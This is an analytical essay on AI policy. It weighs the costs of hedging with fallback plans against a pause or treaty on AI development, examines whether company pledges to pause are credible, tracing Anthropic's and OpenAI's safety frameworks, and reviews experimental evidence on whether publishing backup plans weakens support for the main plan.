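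Most of the gain comes from the first few dollars. Moving just 1% of the budget raises the chance to 61.3%. This is partly a product of the square root, which makes the first dollar spent on anything extremely useful. Real projects often need a minimum amount before they achieve anything, and changing the assumptions changes the answer:

| Illustrative case | Everything to the main plan | A tenth to the fallback |
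|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns for both | 60% | 62% |
| Fallback shares the main plan's weaknesses (0.1 instead of 0.4 in its formula) | 60% | 58% |
| Fallback needs a fifth of the budget to work at all | 60% | 57% |
| Every dollar is equally useful within each plan (no square roots) | 60% | 56% |
| Main plan works only if fully funded | 60% | 13% |

The general rule is to move a little more money to the fallback as long as:

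(1 − p) × q′ > (1 − q) × p′

where p′ and q′ are the amounts that a little more money would add to each plan's chance. Extra money for the fallback matters only if the main plan fails, and extra money for the main plan matters only if the fallback would fail. Hedging therefore pays when the main plan's last dollars are doing little, and hurts when the main plan has a minimum scale.

Alignment research probably has diminishing returns, so a tenth less funding would mostly mean dropping the least promising projects. A halt to AI development needs a minimum number of countries more than a minimum budget. Scher and colleagues expect that if the US and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up with them, likely in a couple of years. A treaty that limited chips but not algorithms would also let some development continue. Diplomats can give up some of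 their budget for a fallback, but they can't give up worldwide enforcement or limits on algorithms.

### Published figures

Verification hardware for Plan A would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives a similar figure for one component, network taps, which copy a data centre's traffic so that inspectors can check it. Taps on the links inside the building would make up about 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's total cost. They would probably have to sample the traffic at random, because there is too much to capture in full.

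*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on getting data centres running sooner, comes closest to putting a price on a pause. Using a model, it estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime.

| Hedge or delay | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verification hardware for Plan A | 80,000 Hours | Single-digit billions, then 0.1–1% per new data centre |
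| Network taps on a data centre's external links | Cankaya | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost |
| Network taps on its internal links | Cankaya | About 0.2–1.5% |
| Computers for testing verification prototypes | Fist and colleagues | Possibly tens of millions of dollars |
| A stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the US government | Fist and colleagues | At least $84 million a year |
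| A US early-warning system for new pathogens | Fist and colleagues | $80 million a year |
| Opening one 100-megawatt data centre a year late | Carnegie Endowment | Over $500 million, or more than 5% of its lifetime value |

Fist and colleagues also cite the America First Policy Institute's recommendation of $50–100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is mildly reassuring that two think tanks arrived at similar figures, but Fist and colleagues say that managing a coordinated response to automated AI research would probably take much more.

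These are small sums for the industry. The five largest American cloud and AI infrastructure companies have committed $660–690 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), so $84 million is a little over an hour of their spending. The Forum also cites a McKinsey projection of $5.2 trillion in spending on AI data centres through 2030. At Plan A's rates, verification hardware for all of those data centres would cost roughly $5–52 billion.

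Verification hardware might be worth buying even if a deal is unlikely. Suppose that after a deal, a data centre without the hardware would stand idle for a year while engineers built it, and that this would cost 5% of the centre's value, as in Carnegie's example. If the chance of a deal is 10%, the owner should be willing to spend up to 0.5% of the centre's value on the hardware. That is about the middle of Plan A's range, so the purchase is a close call on money alone. Companies would also gain little from buying the hardware by themselves, since it would save time only if a government trusted it.

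Nobody seems to have published a total cost for a full halt or for Barnett and Scher's Off Switch. The main text of Scher and colleagues' proposal does not quantify the drawbacks of a halt. Applied to 10 gigawatts of data centres, Carnegie's figure gives more than $50 billion for a year's delay. This is a poor substitute for a total because it assumes that the rest of the industry carries on as normal and leaves out everything users would have gained.

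The economic gains lost to a halt could be its largest cost by far. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth something like $40 trillion a year. If AI is close to doing that, each year of delay is very expensive. But AI that could replace every worker is also the kind that might take over, so expecting it soon is also a reason to favor a halt. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly should think that a halt would cost less and prevent less.

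### When there may be no time

Money spent on a hedge is wasted if advanced AI arrives before the hedge is ready. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. They concede that on the shortest of these timelines, many of the institutions and research programmes they discuss would not be ready in time. If Kokotajlo's median date of late 2028 for automated AI research is right, a reserve that takes three years to build will more likely than not miss the start of the most dangerous period. Its builders could have spent those years making today's models safer.

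The usual reply is that some preparations help in every future, such as government expertise in testing AI, which Sarma and colleagues recommend on any timeline. Fist and colleagues apply five tests to any proposed policy. It should:

- target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research;
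- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Using AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software is clearly a worthwhile hedge because it protects hospitals and banks from ordinary criminals. It is also urgent. Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. If society can withstand more capable AI, governments can also wait longer before slowing AI development.

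A policy can help in every future without being the best use of time. Suppose hiring government testers raises the chance of a safe transition by one percentage point in every future. A crash programme at the AI companies raises it by five points if AI arrives within two years, which has a 30% chance of happening, and does nothing otherwise. The crash programme raises the chance by 1.5 points on average, so a planner who can do only one should choose it.

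At the prices in the table, governments can afford both, but they will find it harder to get enough experts. The case against hedging under short timelines is therefore strongest when the same few people would have to do all the work. Prize competitions, which Fist and colleagues recommend for verification technology, partly avoid this shortage. The funder pays whoever solves a stated problem, which can attract engineers who have never worked on AI safety. If nobody succeeds, the funder keeps most of the money.

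## Promises that bind and plans that can change

When a company hedges by preparing a way out of a promise, the promise also becomes harder to believe. If its rivals doubt that it will pause, they have less reason to pause themselves.

### Why a way out weakens a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy knows it will fight and may decide not to attack. Keeping the bridge would give the army a better fallback but weaken its threat to fight. Economists call a promise or threat a credible commitment if others have good reason to think its maker will carry it out.

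Even sincere promises can lack credibility. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build dams there. But once people live on the plain, protecting them is the best choice, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. This problem is called time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce is not the best one to carry out when the time comes.

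Suppose an AI company promises to stop training when its models reach a certain threshold. Pausing would cost it c in lost revenue and lost lead, and breaking the promise would cost it r in reputation. If the company considers only its own interests, it will pause when:

r ≥ c

A company that promises to pause can compare c, the cost of pausing, with r, the cost of breaking the promise. Its rivals can make the same comparison, so they will believe the promise only if r is at least c. If pausing would cost $4 billion and breaking the promise would cost $1 billion in lost customers and staff, nobody should believe the promise, including the company's own safety team.

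These numbers also change over time. If a pause would cost a young company $100 million, and that cost triples each year while r stays at $1 billion, the promise is credible for just over two years. A pledge to pause is easiest to believe when it matters least, while the company is small and the threshold is far away.

An exception in the promise lowers r. If the promise lets the company carry on when its rivals are reckless, the company can say that they were. If half the people who would have blamed the company accept this excuse, it loses about half as much by breaking the promise.

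### What rigid promises cost

An army that has burned its bridge is in trouble if it later needs to retreat. Suppose a pause loses 4 points and prevents a loss of 20 if the model is dangerous. The company set its threshold years ago, and a model that reaches it has a 50% chance of being dangerous.

| Company | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Must pause every time | 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 |
| Free to choose, and always judges correctly | 0.5 × (20 − 4) = 8 |
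| Free to choose, but bears only a tenth of the harm | 0, because it never gives up 4 to save 2 |

Leaving the company free to decide is better than a rigid promise if the company would pause in more than 75% of the dangerous cases and never pause needlessly. The rigid promise is better than nothing if the threshold is right more than 20% of the time, by the same C / A rule that applies to abandoning a main plan. It is hard to be confident that a threshold written in 2023 will be right even 20% of the time for the models of 2027.

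### A minimum, with freedom above it

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this trade-off in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). They considered a person who wants to save but expects both temptation to spend and real needs, such as a medical bill, that nobody else can verify. They proved that the best rule this person can impose on their future self always includes a minimum level of saving. Under certain conditions the rule contains nothing else, so the person is free to choose any amount above the minimum.

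Suppose an AI company divides its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable. The right split is half and half in a calm year, but a quarter for safety and three quarters for capability in a desperate year, when a reckless rival is close behind. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between these two. Outsiders can't tell what sort of year it is, and the company's leaders value safety at only 80% of its true worth. Suppose also that each doubling of either kind of work adds as much value as the one before.

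| Right amount of capability work per unit of safety work | Right share for safety | Share the company would choose | Share with the best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calm) | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 24% | 29% |
| 3 (desperate) | 25% | 21% | 29% |

The best minimum is about 29%. It affects only the years in the lower half of the table, from 2 to 3, and is the right share for the average of those years. The company spends slightly too much on safety in the most desperate years and too little in the calm ones.

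A minimum is the whole of the best rule only if three things are true:

- The temptation always pulls the same way. Leaders who sometimes cared too little about capability would need a maximum as well.
- Outsiders can't verify the need. If they could, the rule could make exceptions for real emergencies.
- Severe needs are not too much rarer than mild ones. Otherwise it can be better to forbid a middle range of choices, because most of the people who would have chosen it will move up.

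In symbols, if θ is the need, f(θ) is how likely it is, and β is the weight the leaders give to safety (0.8 here), the last condition is:

θ × f′(θ) / f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β) / (1 − β)

This inequality has to hold for needs too mild for the minimum to matter. When β is 0.8, the right-hand side is −6, so a need that is 1% greater can be at most about 6% less likely.

For AI, the minimum could be a set of measures that a company should keep up even in its most desperate year, such as monitoring every training run, testing models before release, guarding against theft, telling a government about serious incidents and reserving a set share of computing power for safety research. A pause doesn't fit because pausing isn't right in every situation. Unlike a pause that depends on a threshold, these measures also apply whatever the company's tests find, so its leaders have no reason to hope that a model falls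 just short of the threshold.

The economists also assume that the person can bind their future self, but a company that can rewrite its own rules can drop its minimum whenever it wants.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements (Anthropic, 2023). The company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

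Parts of the 2023 policy would have made the promise easier to keep. The company would test its models after each fourfold increase in effective computing power, and aimed to set its warning signs sixfold below the dangerous level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which lowers c and so helps as much as raising r.

Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. It added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not justify its own being dangerous.

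In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still said it would pause training if it lacked the required security. But its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could first approve substitutes that were quicker to put in place and gave the same assurance, and the company expected to need stricter steps only rarely.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) removed the unilateral pledge. It separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the pledge, the company publishes safety goals, grades itself on them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. The new version also drops most of the reasoning in the 2023 footnote. Anthropic can now justify going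 ahead partly by comparing its models with its rivals', but if that comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons:

- It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.
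- The US government has moved slowly on AI safety and has put competitiveness first.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest requirements. RAND has said that its top standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible".

The policy itself adds that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the playbook of helpful plays in 2023, now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old pledge was distorting the company's judgement. Anthropic would have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

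Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. When he helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea in 2023, the introduction to it suggested that a company could continue if its rivals' work was too dangerous and it had tried everything else, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself in advance.

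Anthropic's leaders dropped the pledge when they thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, shortly before keeping it might have become very expensive. Kydland and Prescott's theory of time inconsistency would have predicted that. Karnofsky says the pledge was a mistake from the start. Both explanations predict the same action at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which is right.

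Karnofsky answers several objections to the change. One is that Anthropic has told its rivals they can lower their standards too. He replies that companies were never going to pause alone, and that abandoning the pledge at the last moment would have sent a worse signal. Another is that Anthropic could have kept the pledge until it had to invoke the exception, and that invoking it might have alarmed the public. He thinks the evidence would have been too ambiguous for people to take much notice.

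A third objection is that the company could have published its new reports and goals without dropping anything. Karnofsky says staff would then have had two incompatible plans, one ambitious but achievable and the other aimed at making risks very low whatever it took. A commenter on his post had expected the weakened commitments and was more upset that Karnofsky was, in their view, "shirking" responsibility over government regulation.

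Karnofsky is right that severely penalizing an honest test result is dangerous. But that is an argument for replacing the pause with firm minimum standards, and Anthropic did so only in part. It says it will maintain or improve its protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Most of its other firm commitments concern publishing and reviewing documents, and it describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments". Version 3.0 also drops the governance commitment to manage the company's finances so that it can afford a pause, so c may have risen too.

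The change doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors, who later invested $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Customers, employees and governments may have reacted differently, but r was clearly too small to prevent the change.

After dropping the pledge, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it halted some work that summer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any safety incident. Anthropic has therefore made short pauses at its own discretion, but nobody knows whether it would make a long one.

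### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added an exception for competition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The announcement said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to that line.

The full clause is stricter than the announcement. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what its rival has done. It can then loosen its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

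If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a reckless rival's scored 20, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 21. The condition about overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it. OpenAI could argue that people who want to misuse AI will use the rival's model anyway, so weakening its own safeguards adds little danger. Several companies could each make this argument about the same rival and end up not much safer than the rival.

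Still, the requirement to announce the change is useful, because a company that must say publicly that it is lowering its standards, and why, gives critics something to check.

The 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. This was a sensible deadline, but OpenAI missed it. According to Axios, the company was still working on the rewrite in mid-August. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra Critical on 1 September, its link to the framework still led to the 2025 update.

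### One step alone and two together

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, but the other two depend on what others do. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

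This division is sensible because hosting evaluators is a small burden for a company even if nobody copies it, so r doesn't have to be large for the promise to be credible, whereas a company that slows down alone could lose its lead. OpenAI's pledge also suggests that one company taking on a small burden can lead a rival to do the same, but it isn't evidence that rivals would copy a company that took on a large one.

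On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other news reports, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies may well keep this promise, because appointing an auditor and a committee is far easier than pausing. The accord would be more useful if the auditors could publish their findings, since other companies could then see who was actually being careful.

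An InfoCom article of 1 December describes a further proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want the industry to adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise them as confidence in safety methods grows. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits. Amodei had presented his own proposals for laws on the pace of AI development a few hours earlier.

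OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare across laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. The yardstick isn't ready to support a shared limit, which would need a measurement that competing laboratories trust.

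### Keeping promises without making them rigid

**Conditional commitments** let a company promise to be careful if others are. Anthropic's policy has two that could delay its work. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

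Neither commitment applies in the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. If four competitors each have an independent 70% chance of proving that they are careful, all four will do so only 24% of the time. Karnofsky says these commitments are meant to signal intentions and won't solve the coordination problem.

Companies could also get stuck waiting for one another to go first. Treaties avoid this by taking effect only once enough countries have joined. The Paris climate agreement, for example, required at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions. AI companies could similarly sign a pledge to pause that binds nobody until every leading developer has signed. A company could then sign early without being bound before its rivals, and any company that refused would stand out.

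**Outside evaluators** make it harder to break a promise quietly. If people notice a broken promise only with probability d, the condition for keeping it becomes:

d × r ≥ c

If r is 6 and c is 4, a company will break its promise when people would notice only half the time, because its expected loss from breaking it is 3, which is less than c. If evaluators raise d to 90%, the expected loss rises to 5.4, and the company does better to keep its promise.

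This works only if evaluators can say what they find. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers with no financial interest in the company would see its risk report with only legally necessary redactions, and the company would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. That is much better than giving the public a summary. But review is compulsory only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Karnofsky concedes that the threshold should probably be lower, but says suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the non-profits that might do the work. In April the company gave its Trust the power to request reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

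**Scheduled reviews** let a company change its rules at fixed times instead of whenever they become inconvenient. Anthropic publishes its reports on a schedule, and Karnofsky has seen colleagues hesitate to weaken a safeguard because they would have to explain it in the next update. But Anthropic has no schedule for revising the policy itself. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026, though many of the changes were minor or made the policy stricter. If a company could loosen its rules only once a year, on a fixed date, it would be less able to do so just before a model crossed a threshold. It would still need an exception for emergencies, and the 2023 policy's requirement to consult governments is a good starting point for one.

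**Automatic execution** takes the decision away from the people who would be tempted to break the promise. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts does this for a single activity. To cover a whole strategy, a company could deposit money with an independent trustee and lose it if it failed to pause. The deposit would have to be at least c − r, which is $3 billion if the pause costs $4 billion and breaking the promise costs $1 billion.

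The deposit would make the promise credible, but it would also bring back the pressure Karnofsky described, since a test result could cost the company $3 billion. So someone else would have to run the tests. Anthropic has found such thresholds ambiguous, so the trustee might also punish a company for a reasonable decision. Automatic execution is therefore safest for short stops and for things outsiders can easily check, such as whether the company published its report on time or let the evaluators in.

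## Whether announcing a fallback weakens the main plan

A promise to pause has to be public to influence rivals, but a company or government can prepare a fallback without telling anyone. It might prefer to keep quiet because of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when they have, or think they have, protection against the consequences. A cyclist with theft insurance, for example, may stop using a second lock.

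For a transition plan, the worry has four steps:

1. Planners publish a fallback.
2. People conclude that they could survive the failure of the main plan.
3. Supporters push less hard for the main plan, or opponents cite the fallback as a reason to go ahead without it.
4. The main plan becomes less likely to succeed, and this does more harm than the fallback does good.

One AI version of this problem involves alignment methods that need little extra computing power. If researchers publish a promising one, companies can cite it as a reason to go full speed, even though nobody has tried it on a very capable system. Some relaxation would be reasonable, because developers might adopt such a method voluntarily, which would make a treaty less necessary. But people may relax as if the method were sure to work when its inventors give it only even odds.

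A president who dislikes the idea of a treaty could also cite the Plan C roadmap as proof that America can stay ahead safely, and leave out its warning about a takeover.

### How much pressure the main plan can lose

The fourth step is the one that decides whether publishing is a mistake. Suppose, as before, that the world gets through safely 85% of the time with a deal. Publishing a plan for the no-deal case raises the chance of safety without a deal from u to v, but lowers the chance of a deal from d to d′. Publishing helps when:

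d′ × 0.85 + (1 − d′) × v > d × 0.85 + (1 − d) × u

If u is 30%, the chance of a deal can fall this far before publishing does more harm than good:

| Chance of a deal before publishing | If the fallback raises safety without a deal to 40% | If it raises it only to 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | To zero | To 6.6% |
| 25% | To 8% | To 22% |
| 50% | To 39% | To 48% |

Publishing a good fallback risks little for those who think a deal is unlikely, as the AI Futures Project does, but anyone who gives a deal even odds should be much more careful. A treaty campaigner and an alignment researcher could therefore agree on how good a fallback is and still disagree about whether to publish it. A weak fallback is risky to publish in either case, because even a small loss of support for the deal outweighs its benefit.

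### Experiments on backup plans

Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, tested whether people try less hard once they have thought about what to do if they fail. In four experiments, they asked people to unscramble sentences and promised a small reward for doing well. Some participants first had to think of another way to get something similar. For example, people trying to win a free snack thought about where else on campus they could find free food.

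| Reward | Participants | Sentences solved without a backup plan | Sentences solved with one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free snack | 160 | 4.48 | 4.21 | −6% |
| Skipping a five-minute study | 119 | 7.23 | 6.67 | −8% |
| Skipping a five-minute study | 368 | 7.14 | 6.80 | −5% |
| An extra dollar | 134 | 3.32 | 2.38 | −28% |

In the dollar experiment, people with a backup plan also said they wanted the money less, and this accounted for about a third of the difference. They were no more distracted than the others. Results from an extra comparison group in each of the two middle experiments suggest that tiredness from brainstorming was not the cause.

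The effect appeared all four times, but it was mostly small, and a direct replication is hard to find. The tasks took about ten minutes and little was at stake. Shin and Milkman limit their claim to goals that people reach through effort. A treaty depends partly on the effort of diplomats and campaigners, but also on things they can't control, such as whether the Chinese government wants one.

One comparison group read a list of easy ways to save five minutes without being asked to make a plan. They solved 7.18 sentences, about as many as people with no backup plan. Reading somebody else's fallback may therefore do less harm than making one's own. If that holds for AI, a published roadmap should worry treaty supporters less than a White House team that has spent six months planning for treaty talks to fail.

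Shin and Milkman also found that a second way of reaching the *same* goal made people more committed to it, while a backup plan for a different goal made them want the original less. Treaty supporters could use this by planning for inspectors to check chips by hand if the monitoring devices fail. That would be a second way to make the treaty work, whereas backing a careful company would serve a different goal.

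A fallback can also do damage if people switch to it too soon, as Napolitano and Freund describe in *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*. Their five studies were mostly correlational. In the fourth, 204 people took part in a simulated negotiation. Simply having a backup plan did no harm, but people who thought their backup plan was very useful did worse because they were more likely to give up on the original approach. A government whose backup is an impressive plan for winning the AI race might likewise leave the talks too early. Agreeing in advance on what counts as failure would make this less likely.

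Trying less hard when there is a fallback can also be sensible. In the laboratory study *Do Resit Exams Promote Lower Investments of Study Time?*, people who knew they could retake a fictional exam studied less for the first attempt, which the study calls rational. *Controlling the Resit Effect by Means of Investment Depreciation* treats a resit as a simple backup plan and compares students' strategies by their expected payoff, without assuming that a resit makes students want to pass any less.

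Suppose ten hours of study give an 80% chance of passing and five hours give 60%. Passing is worth 100 points to the student, and each hour of study subtracts 3. With one attempt, the student should study for ten hours. With a resit available, the student should study for five hours, then for ten before the resit if they fail. The chance of passing the first exam drops from 80% to 60%, but the chance of passing eventually rises to 92%.

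So a fall in effort doesn't show that the fallback was a mistake. But the student can retake the same exam and bears all the harm of failing. In AI policy, the fallback is usually worse than the main plan, a catastrophe may leave nobody to try again, and the people who reduce their effort often bear only part of the harm.

### What geoengineering shows

The closest large-scale parallel is in climate policy. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with particles released high in the atmosphere. Critics fear that talking about it will weaken support for cutting emissions. Researchers have tested this on members of the public, with mixed results.

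Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, ran a field experiment with more than 650 people. Those who learned about aerosol injection did more to cut emissions than those who had not, apparently because the idea alarmed them. Kahan and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, studied 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, and found that those who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group.

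Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* that Americans who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. Describing it as a small part of the solution weakened this effect.

A related study, *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, 2017), asked 984 American adults about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Learning about some of these made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for cutting emissions. Learning about planting forests did not have this indirect effect.

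These findings fit together fairly well if people relax when a fallback looks like a solution and try harder when it looks frightening. Napolitano and Freund's negotiators fit this pattern, since the harm came from thinking the backup plan was very useful. An AI fallback in which China wrecks American data centres is unlikely to make anyone complacent. One in which a careful company spends its lead on safety sounds much more reassuring, so its odds of failure need to be as prominent as the plan.

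Fear of moral hazard can do damage even when the moral hazard doesn't occur. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) reports an experiment in which groups of players tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected the others to stop, so they held back a measure that would have made everyone better off. AI planners who keep a good fallback secret for fear of weakening the main plan might be making the same mistake.

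These experiments are moderately good evidence about how ordinary people react to reading about a fallback, although they mostly measured reactions soon afterwards. They are weak evidence about step 3's other route, in which opponents use the fallback as an argument. A few officials and executives will decide most of AI policy, and some of them already want to go faster. A fallback could give those people an argument for doing so without changing their minds.

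Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI plans, though it would be easy. One group could read a treaty proposal, a second could read the proposal and a plan for a careful company, and a third could read both documents with the odds of failure stated prominently. If half of people initially support the treaty, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in support. Running the experiment on congressional staff would be more useful but much harder.

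### When publishing strengthens the main plan

People may take a plan more seriously if its authors have thought about how it could fail. This probably applies most to expert readers, who will look for missing steps anyway.

A public fallback can also make a threat to walk away believable, which can win better terms but make a deal less likely. Suppose a deal would be worth 100 points to the US and China together, and that without a deal the US would get 40 and China 30. If they split the 30-point gain equally, the US ends up with 55. If the US then publishes a convincing fallback worth 60 to it, it can hold out for 65. But the gain from a deal has shrunk from 30 points to 10, so a domestic dispute that reduced the deal's value to either government by 15 points would now be enough to prevent it.

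Publishing can also show that a company is sincerely alarmed, provided it costs something. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works only if the action is worth taking for people who mean it and not for people who don't. A company should build an emergency capability when:

cost < value of public trust + chance of disaster × loss it would avert

Suppose the trust a company gains by having a fallback is worth $100 million, and the fallback would save it $2 billion in a disaster. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 30% should pay up to $700 million for the fallback, and one that puts it at 2% should pay up to $140 million. If a company spends $400 million on trained staff and a tested shutdown procedure, outsiders can infer that it is worried. They can infer almost nothing from a $5 million document, because either company would pay for it.

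This is why public warnings from AI companies persuade fewer people than they might. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* contrasts the warnings with the companies' bigger models and plans to sell shares to the public. Resigning requires a greater sacrifice than issuing a warning. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September to raise the alarm, and said that executives who try to sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

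### The companies' private rehearsals

A month later, Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

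The rehearsals Curi describes are mainly about politics. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, but would run into an ill-informed Congress, an economy that depends on building data centres, and dangerous models that anyone can already download. The companies are trying to educate members of Congress now. They don't expect regulation to pass before a disaster, but they want to shape the laws that would follow one. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

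This is some evidence that the executives believe their own warnings, since people rarely rehearse in private to impress the public. But a company that thought its products were safe would also want a plan for a public panic. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* treats the planning as a sign that some leaders take the danger seriously. *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*, from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24, concludes that the companies fear public anger more than the harm. It also quotes Sam Altman telling Politico that the world should accept that some bad things will happen for the sake of the technology. Presenting a fallback that way would encourage the second step of the worry, because it makes the disaster sound like a normal consequence of the technology.

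Other reactions split in a similar way:

- PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident" Is 'Inevitable'* (2026) treats the rehearsals as proof that the companies are responsible, and argues against halting AI development. This is the third step of the worry in practice.
- Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot 'Day After' Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) predicts that no amount of preparation will save the companies from being broken up once Americans associate AI with collapsing infrastructure.
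- Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* calls such exercises normal for a big organisation but no comfort.

The writers may well have held these opinions already, so a few articles are poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. The articles do show that a secret fallback can become public. Once it leaks, the company can't choose how people first hear about it or which caveats come with it.

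Companies can also publish part of a fallback. Google DeepMind, for example, says that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council will review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold (quoted in *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, which covers the companies' 2025 frameworks). Outsiders learn who approves the plan but not what it contains.

| Fallback | What outsiders can do | What can go wrong |
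|---|---|---|
| Secret, like the rehearsals | Almost nothing, unless it leaks | Banks, hospitals and regulators can't prepare for it |
| Partly published, like Google DeepMind's response plan | Check who decides | The approval process may have no workable plan behind it |
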